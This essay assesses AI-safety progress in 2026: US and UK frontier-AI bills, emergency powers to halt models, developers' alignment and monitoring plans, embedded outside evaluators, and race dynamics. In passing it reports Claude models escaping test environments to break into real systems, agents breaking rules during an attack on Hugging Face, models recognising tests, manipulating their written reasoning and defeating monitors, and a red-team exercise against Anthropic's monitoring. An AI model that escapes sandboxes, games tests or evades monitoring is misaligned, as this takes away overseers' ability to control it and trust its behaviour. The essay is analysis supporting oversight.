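The case shows that the US government can end public access to a model in an evening, with no hearing and no published evidence, which is more power than many people assumed it had. But the order worked because Anthropic obeyed and the models ran on computers it controlled. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. As Anthropic described it, the order also concerned who could use the models, and would not have stopped the company's American staff from using Mythos 5 to help build a successor. Stopping that would require power over development, which export controls provide only indirectly.

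### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Congress has considered creating such a power. The main federal bill of autumn 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. It would sort developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations into three tiers. All would have to publish reports on new models and report critical incidents. Those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and have revenue above $50 million would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit.

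The top tier consists of developers that have spent at least $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion. Each would have to retain an "independent verification organization", an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department that can see unredacted records at any time. The auditor would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under this standard, a very dangerous model could pass if it were also expected to be very useful.

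Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after preliminarily determining that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. A suspension order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 more to decide. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

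The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would have to make a formal written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings. With a narrow exception, courts could not intervene until the final order, and they would then mostly consider whether the Secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an order, and wilful violations would be crimes.

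On 16 October, Politico published a competing draft that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The two texts use the same threshold for harm and differ mainly on who must be convinced that it has been met.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may block a model | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Harm feared | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
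| Source of the harm | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed without human oversight, or evading control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, or evading control |
| Timing | Imminent | Imminent |
| Outside auditors | Licensed | Registered, but not licensed |

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the Commerce Department could not act alone even if it concluded that a model posed an imminent risk, and that no other federal agency could halt a model either. Those rules would probably have made the June order illegal.

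In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions from people who had read the draft bill. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI safety laws, thought it might make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it already is. He objected that the government would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would owe the government's view no deference and would have to consider the harm to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also thought it could make sense to limit emergency powers if you didn't trust the president to use them responsibly.

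Anthropic might sincerely want a judge involved. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and the June order followed. A judge can act within hours in an emergency, so involving one need not cause serious delay. The demanding standard of proof is a bigger problem, because evidence about what a new model might do will nearly always be incomplete.

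The word "imminent" is a problem in both texts. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticises the threshold because the government couldn't act against a model likely to kill only a few people. For the risk of losing control, though, the requirement that harm be imminent matters more than the number of deaths required. The July attack did far less than $1 billion of damage, so to act, the Secretary or a judge would have had to conclude that something far worse was about to happen. If models can recognise tests and behave well in them, there might be no clear sign of such a catastrophe before it happens. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

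The July text has one real advantage over the European and Californian laws in that it covers development and internal use. An official alarmed about a system still in training could order a halt. Whether the official would know enough to be alarmed depends on the auditors and on the new Commerce office that would license them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does too little to set up that office.

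Neither text has become law. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that in the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risk.

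Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, but they will still normally need Republican votes to pass a bill. As Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill normally needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need 4 Republican senators. Overriding a veto from Trump takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks passing a bill is probably possible, but that overriding a veto would be pretty hard at today's level of concern, unless the rules were so weak that they hardly mattered. He expects more from measures that both parties already like, such as protecting whistleblowers and making companies guard their models against theft.

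### Bills to ban superintelligence

Two bills introduced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the first, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, in the House of Commons on 8 September. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. It would ban developing, deploying or operating such a system, let the government monitor and restrict "precursors" (resources that could contribute to one), and commit Britain to seeking an international ban.

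Within a week, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and the government had answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law without government help. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, little was likely to come of the bill's second reading, scheduled for 13 November. The government has also rejected a more modest proposal for a "kill switch", which TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* describes as a last resort for halting a runaway system before it reaches critical infrastructure.

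On 3 September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which they introduced three weeks later. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, nobody could train or modify such a system, or deploy one that was not already released. Companies could face what Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* calls "the corporate death penalty", and people who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

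The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. For that wording, the objection looks right, because today's best models match skilled people at a great many tasks. Other accounts of the bill set a higher bar, exceeding people in most domains, but a court would still have to decide which domains count.

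Sobel's definition avoids this because it depends on what a system could do to a government. No current model is likely to meet it. But it creates the opposite problem, because until a system tries to overpower the authorities, it is hard to prove that it could. In practice the government would have to rely mainly on the rules on precursors, and decide how much computing power, or which research, comes too close to such a system.

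The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the American bill. The engineer thought the most likely result of the present course was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, but Trump could still veto it.

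Both bills include a search for international agreement because a ban in one country would leave everyone else free to continue. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's head, Miotti, argues that only a worldwide prohibition would remove the danger and that slowing down would do nothing about it. The second claim is too strong, because slowing down could leave more time to solve alignment or to negotiate the prohibition he wants. But his proposal is close to what Yudkowsky's argument requires, and no bill in either legislature proposed anything similar in 2022.

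### Do weak laws lead to stronger ones?

Supporters of disclosure laws see them as a start. They argue that officials can't sensibly order a company to stop if they don't know what it is building or what has gone wrong, and that a reported incident can persuade lawmakers to do more. The FRONTIER Act is some evidence that disclosure laws can lead to stronger ones. It takes its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word from SB 53, then adds licensed auditors and emergency orders. It also counts loss of control as an incident even if no one is hurt, which SB 53 does not. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart", but one with strong enforcement powers.

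Critics worry that a weak law satisfies the demand for a strong one. California and New York both began with bills that would have banned releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and both ended with laws requiring disclosure. In California, the weaker law didn't really displace the stronger one, because the stronger bill had already failed a year before SB 53 passed. New York is better evidence for the critics, because the legislature had passed the stronger text and SB 53 gave Hochul a ready model for weakening it.

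Congress overriding the states is the clearest way for a weak law to replace a stronger one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Another attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the attempts since then has been a statute, so the frontier laws still stand.

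Pressure from Washington has still had some effect. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill died after passing a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator by more than two to one.

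Industry has a reasonable case for uniform rules. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, argued at a debate in December that conflicting state laws cost small businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is stronger for ordinary AI products than for frontier safety, because SB 53's heaviest duties fall on a handful of companies with revenue above $500 million, which can afford to file similar reports in several states.

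In its July form, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. A state could not have responded to the July attack by requiring more. But the federal government would have gained the power to stop a model, so there was at least a case for the trade. Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same areas while giving the federal government much less power. Calvin thought the draft would also keep state courts from suspending a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Mowshowitz saw it as an attempt to get the override through while Republicans still held Congress. Anthropic had itself written in June that Congress should not override the states without a rigorous federal regime.

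A federal law could instead leave stronger state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an outline Trahan released on 19 November, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Even a fairly weak federal law would then be hard to call a substitute for stronger ones, because California could still pass SB 1047 again. The only remaining argument against the federal law would be that it uses up political effort. Somebody would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective", and developers would have good reason to fight over that in court.

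## Is there a plan now? Developers' strategies and the research effort behind them

The safety frameworks that California now requires don't explain how anyone will make a superintelligence safe. Item 42 of *AGI Ruin* calls for a written, public plan that explains this and has no "giant visible gaping holes".

Almost any plan for something new will have holes, so a reasonable version of the requirement is that the plan should answer the first serious objection a competent critic would raise, even if the critic isn't fully convinced. Yudkowsky doesn't insist on agreeing with the plan. In late 2022, he and Nate Soares disagreed with OpenAI's plan to use relatively unaligned AI to help align other AI, but they still thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had published it. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. A plan not to build superintelligence would also count,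 and MIRI has since proposed a treaty for that, but developers have mostly written about how to build it.

### One generation at a time

OpenAI's most ambitious plan was the Superalignment programme, which it announced in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI gave them four years to solve the main technical problems and promised them 20% of the computing power it had already secured. They wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run many copies of it to work out how to align more capable systems.

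The team first had to be able to trust this automated researcher. The team planned to use other AI systems to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone, and to search the model's behaviour and inner workings for problems. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

Most later plans share the same underlying idea. Nobody knows how to supervise a system far more intelligent than any person, but people may be able to supervise one slightly more capable than its predecessor, especially with the predecessor's help. Once they have aligned the new system, they use it to help train and check the next one, and so on.

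The Superalignment team published some evidence for this in December 2023. Its researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label the answers to a set of language tasks, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. GPT-4 performed much better than the weaker model, at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It had apparently learned the intended tasks without copying all of the weaker model's errors. But it did worse than it would have with correct labels, and the method worked poorly for predicting which answers people prefer, which is closer to what alignment needs.

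Small losses matter because they accumulate. To take invented numbers, if each generation has a 95% chance of passing good values on to the next, the chance that ten handovers all succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If researchers catch half of the failures and retrain those models, the chance rises to about 77%. This assumes that every step is equally hard, which is probably too optimistic. People will find later models' work harder to judge, so failures are likely to become more common and easier to miss.

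Someone also has to judge whether the automated researcher's work is good. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that the field of AI safety had no way to recognise real progress if it happened. If people can't tell good alignment research from bad when other people write it, they are unlikely to do better when an AI system produces thousands of papers, some of which may be meant to mislead.

Defenders of the approach can compare it to hiring. Managers often employ people more competent than themselves, and they protect themselves by checking results, asking other experts and starting new staff on less important work. Defenders can also point to models that researchers have misaligned on purpose, which make it possible to test whether the checks find a known flaw. These replies are fairly good for a system near human level but much weaker for one that could see through the checks. A planted flaw may also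 be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

OpenAI never found out whether the method works. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its work elsewhere. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and people who knew the team's work told reporters that it never got its promised share of computing power. The closure is poor evidence about the method itself, but it shows how easily a company can drop a plan.

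### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Google DeepMind's safety team published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the team divides the danger into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two.

It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers train the model to be aligned, and they also put security measures around it in case the training has failed. Before deploying the model, they must make a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the model is safe to use. They can argue either that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm or that they would catch it if it tried.

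The argument from inability will stop working as models improve, so this approach will eventually rely on catching misbehaviour. That assumes monitoring can keep up with the system's capabilities. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that confinement works only on relatively weak AGI, because a more capable system can defeat the people operating it.

DeepMind's team can reply that its task is smaller. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and security measures may well hold at that level long enough for useful research. That seems plausible, but the paper is then a plan for only the first stage. The team would still need another plan, probably written with help from its AI systems, before anyone built a superintelligence.

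### Anthropic's bumpers

In 2023 Anthropic described three possible futures, in which alignment turns out to be easy, moderately hard or close to impossible, and listed six lines of research. In 2025 Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman set out a more practical proposal on the company's alignment blog, comparing it to the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter.

Developers would train an early AGI with roughly the methods they already use, and test it for misalignment in many different ways. If a test gave a warning, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again, until the warnings stopped.

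This depends on being able to detect misalignment. Bowman thinks that if an early AGI is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal the misalignment in time. He also thinks existing training methods can align an early AGI, at least under ideal circumstances, without any deep breakthrough.

Retraining a model until the warnings stop could produce one that is merely good at avoiding them. Keeping the first model that passes every test selects for passing tests, and models can already recognise some tests. Developers can reduce the problem by holding some tests in reserve and by fixing the cause of a failure without training directly against the warning. These are decent safeguards if the tests are truly different from each other. But if one ability, such as telling a test from real use, lets a model avoid detection by most of them, having many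 tests helps much less than it appears to.

Bowman's proposal also stops at early AGI. The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, tries to infer the rest of the plan from the company's behaviour. On this account, Anthropic means to race to build the most capable AI it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then let AI improve itself from there and gamble on a pivotal act. CA23 considers this one of very few fully laid-out routes to lasting safety, but deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month.

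If that is right, Anthropic has roughly the kind of plan Yudkowsky had in mind. But CA23's reading of the company may be wrong, and even if it is right, the plan isn't public, since a critic had to reconstruct it.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI still wants an automated researcher. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says the company's most urgent aim is to build one, work with it on alignment and find ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams no longer hold sessions to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now do much of that work. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and researchers rarely let agents do high-level planning.

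Pachocki acknowledges weaknesses in current training methods. Rewarding a model for following written principles works well on average but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other rules they should have understood from their training. Another method gives the model examples of good behaviour to generalise from, but enough later training on very hard goals can teach the model to bend its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

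Researchers have no satisfactory theory for predicting what models will do in new situations, so OpenAI relies heavily on watching them. Its main method is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything.

The plan depends on this monitoring, and Pachocki says OpenAI's tests show that the company can rely on it less and less. Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

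Pachocki hopes to combine this kind of monitoring with methods that read a model's inner workings, and to slow down when OpenAI is no longer confident in the monitoring. This is probably the best public answer any developer has given to the obvious objection to its plan, because he raises the objection himself and says what OpenAI would do if the research failed. But slowing down only works if OpenAI does it while its rivals continue developing their models.

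### How insiders and reviewers rate the plans

Evan Hubinger warned in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", referring to his employer, Anthropic. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he thought the company was trying its best but was not clearly on track. He called the risk from existing models "low".

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger wrote that most current models seemed pretty well aligned. If he had to choose, he wrote, he would probably pick what the model Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a typical person would. He worries about later models, partly because researchers have not had models reliably smarter than people to test their methods on.

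Pachocki similarly wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. These admissions are strong evidence because both men have reasons to speak well of their employers' work. Given his job, Hubinger would presumably know if Anthropic secretly had a better plan.

The Future of Life Institute came to much the same view in its summer 2026 index. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ and Google DeepMind a D for existential safety, one of the index's six areas. Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek got an F. The institute's staff found no explicit strategy at any of the nine for keeping AGI aligned or under control, and no numerical limit on the chance of failure. Z.ai said it had an internal strategy but had not published one.

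The institute chose seven experts to set the grades and gave them evidence collected up to 3 June. In this area, the evidence covered each company's published strategy, its monitoring of models used internally, its own safety research and its support for outside researchers. Each expert graded only some of the areas, against fixed standards, and decided how much weight to give each kind of evidence. The institute then averaged the grades.

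The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and its panel includes people who have long warned about extinction, so harsh grades were likely. The standard is also very high, since it requires detailed agendas "highly likely to solve" alignment and control very soon. A D+ therefore doesn't mean Anthropic does little. One reviewer called its plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". But Hubinger's statement supports the main finding, and he had no reason to mark his own company down.

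Developers now have public, written proposals for making systems near human level safe, with at least partial answers to the first objections. This is clearly more than they had in June 2022. For superintelligence, they hope that aligned systems near human level will work out the rest. On a generous reading, the plan that Yudkowsky expected of a surviving world now partly exists, but on his own reading it is still absent.

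Some researchers would say that asking for more is a mistake, because nobody can plan research in detail before knowing what it will find, but that uncertainty isn't a good excuse for having no plan. Redwood Research published a "rough-and-ready playbook" for an imaginary developer called Magma, which covers possible outcomes such as AI systems taking over all the safety work or developers agreeing on a long pause. The playbook cites Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. Any real developer could publish something similar about its own position.

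### Who looks for the flaws

Another mark of a surviving world is that key people look for flaws in their own plans. Pachocki's essay is a good example. Another came in December 2025 from the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models. After reviewing its field's successes and failures, the team said it was giving up its ambition to reverse-engineer models fully and turning to partial methods that it could test on practical tasks.

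Anthropic also publishes risk reports and has promised one every three to six months. Each report describes how its models might cause a catastrophe, assesses the remaining risk and reviews whether the company met its earlier goals. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, but outsiders have often reviewed Anthropic's work without being required to. METR's list of examples includes a review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and a three-week exercise in which a METR staff member attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

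In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR questioned the method of one risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A poor method can give the right answer while models are too weak to do much harm, but it becomes dangerous once they are stronger. Anthropic expects AI systems to do much of the analysis for its risk assessments, and admits that models capable of deception could undermine those assessments. In his commentary on Amodei's second essay about pacing, Mowshowitz says that risk reports often reveal alarming or embarrassing things, but that a company could easily game them if it wanted to.

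Incident reviews have a more mixed record. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from testing environments and broken into real systems. It told Congress that the cases were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that claim. According to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*, Anthropic also froze and overhauled part of its training infrastructure because its checks were struggling to keep up with the creation of new training environments. Anthropic was willing to look for its own mistakes, but it did so after the break-ins.

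### Evaluators inside the companies

The newest idea is to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can examine training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September, comparing the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an early trial. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cover the later agreements.

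| Arrangement | Evaluators | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trial, July to August 2026 | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | A broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details without the evaluators saying so |
| Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Six METR researchers | Their own findings, with Anthropic able to request only narrow kinds of removal, which METR may discuss |
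| OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Six people from Apollo Research, for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential details but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

The trial found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had repaired the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

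The terms have improved since then. METR's team at Anthropic has company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that the company's own risk assessors use. OpenAI has also signed agreements with METR and two research groups, Transluce and Goodfire. But Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Apollo, for example, can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

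Evaluators' independence is another difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with a developer.

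There are also very few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, though he would still rather have them than not.

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's complaint that finding flaws is left to others is true of a developer that embeds an outside evaluator, and can be true of one that has a safety institute test its models. But a developer can use outside checks and still take responsibility for its own plans. Someone who owns no shares in the company may notice mistakes that staff who do own shares have reasons to overlook.

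A better test is what the evaluators examine. Apollo will assess whether training encouraged OpenAI's models to subvert their safeguards, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether the models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The assessment covers important questions about models that already exist or are in training, but it doesn't test the assumption that such models can help people align a superintelligence. For that, the developers still have to find the flaws in their own plans. Pachocki and Hubinger have named some of the biggest, and their companies have kept developing AI, so this mark is partly present too.

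### People and money

Yudkowsky's remaining test was whether half the people going into string theory had gone into alignment instead. Estimates of how many people work on AI safety vary widely, mostly because people define the field differently.

| Estimate | Working on safety | Working on AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, early 2023 | About 300 | Perhaps 100,000 |
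| Stephen McAleese, an independent researcher, 2025 | About 600 on technical work and 500 on policy and other work | Not estimated |
| The film *The AI Doc*, as reported by Tom's Guide in 2026 | Fewer than 200 | More than 20,000 |

On these figures, 100 to 300 people work on capability for each person working on safety. The film's lower number for safety probably reflects a narrower definition, not a shrinking field.

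String theory is a smaller field than Yudkowsky's remark might suggest. There seems to be no official count of string theorists, but their main annual conference draws several hundred people, which suggests there are perhaps one to a few thousand worldwide. Half of each year's entrants to a field that size might be about a hundred people. If this rough guess is right, alignment may already attract about as many people as he asked for. But his comparison was also about exceptional ability, and he thought the work should have started much earlier.

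Money is harder to compare, because developers rarely publish what they spend on safety. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year. OpenAI has given $7.5 million to a fund that the British institute set up for independent alignment research. By comparison, Nathan Calvin puts Anthropic's deals for computing power at $500 billion, in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces.

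That is 500 times Anthropic's own pledge, but the two sums aren't really comparable. The deals may run for a different number of years, and they pay for serving customers and safety research as well as building new models. The pledge is a minimum and may leave out much of Anthropic's other safety work. Even so, spending on safety would have to be many times larger than these pledges to approach spending on capability. Yudkowsky expected a billion dollars to produce mostly noise, so he wouldn't count the money as progress in any case.

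Some work advances both alignment and capabilities. Pachocki points out that training models on human feedback was an advance in alignment and also made AI assistants possible. Headcounts will also become a less useful measure of research effort as AI does more of the research. According to Calvin's list, Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. The share of this automated work that goes to alignment may matter most, but outsiders mostly can't see it. Pachocki says OpenAI has prioritized automated alignment research and self-improving AI over making its models better at mathematics research, but he doesn't say how it divides its effort between the first two.

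He considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits methods that OpenAI had worked on for a long time. But he warns that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence.

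## Promises to hold back, and the race that strains them

If safety work falls behind, developers can slow down until it catches up. People in the industry now call this pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability without stopping them. Developers had promised something similar since 2023. But by early 2026 OpenAI had given itself a way to loosen its promise, and Anthropic had dropped the firmest part of its own. Both cited what rivals might do. This is an example of race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster than it thinks safe because others may not slow down.

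### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers must each choose whether to pace or race without knowing what the other will do. The table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is for one of them.

| | Both pace | It paces, rival races | It races, rival paces | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race | 6 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Both fear a catastrophe | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Ordinary race, with a penalty of 4 for racing | 6 | 1 | 4 | −1 |

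In the ordinary race, a developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the rival paces, and 3 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies that July.

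Fear of a catastrophe makes racing less attractive. In the second row, a developer does best to pace if its rival paces (6 against 5), but it still does best to race if its rival races (2 against 1). Both pacing and both racing are therefore stable, since neither developer gains by changing its mind alone. The outcome depends on trust. If *p* is the chance that the rival paces, the two choices are worth:

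pacing: 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 5*p*

racing: 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*

Pacing is better only if *p* is above one half. Trust is harder to establish with more developers. If a single racer can spoil the arrangement, every rival must pace for it to hold. With seven rivals, each 90% likely to pace, the chance that all seven do is only 48%.

More fear of a catastrophe doesn't always make a developer more willing to hold back, either. A catastrophe caused by a rival would also hurt the developer that had held back, so perhaps that developer's payoff should be 0 instead of 1. It would then need to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would pace too before pacing was worthwhile. This assumes that joining the race makes the outcome less bad, and a developer may well believe that if it thinks it is more careful than its rivals.

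The third row adds a penalty of 4 for racing to the ordinary race, which makes pacing the better choice whatever the other developer does (6 against 4, or 1 against −1). Neither developer has to be afraid or trust the other. Any penalty above 2 would work, because racing gains a developer 2 in this example, but somebody has to detect the racing and collect the penalty. California's frontier law doesn't forbid racing, and its fines are surely far smaller than a lead is worth to one of these companies.

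Real developers have another way out because they choose more than once. Each can hold back for as long as the other does and threaten to race again if the other cheats. This can work even in the ordinary race if each can see what the other is doing and cares enough about the future. It works less well if one expects to win permanently in the next round, as a developer close to recursive self-improvement might.

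So everyone in a race can be sincerely frightened and still keep racing. Concern helps most when it leads to measures that change the competitors' incentives, such as a way to check on rivals or a law with real penalties.

### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set out the safeguards each level required. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready.

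OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. It graded models' risk from low to critical in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Only models that scored "high" or lower after safeguards could "be developed further". Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024.

Such promises are a sensible response to the race. Companies can promise early to stop at some dangerous point, because they give up little by promising while that point is far away. If they all promise, none of them has to stop alone when the time comes.

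Anthropic never promised to stop under all circumstances, though. The first version of its policy allowed it to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version went further: if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that it would then be adding little to the total risk.

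### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and to say in it which risks would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The signers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and no other promise to hold back has covered so much of the industry.

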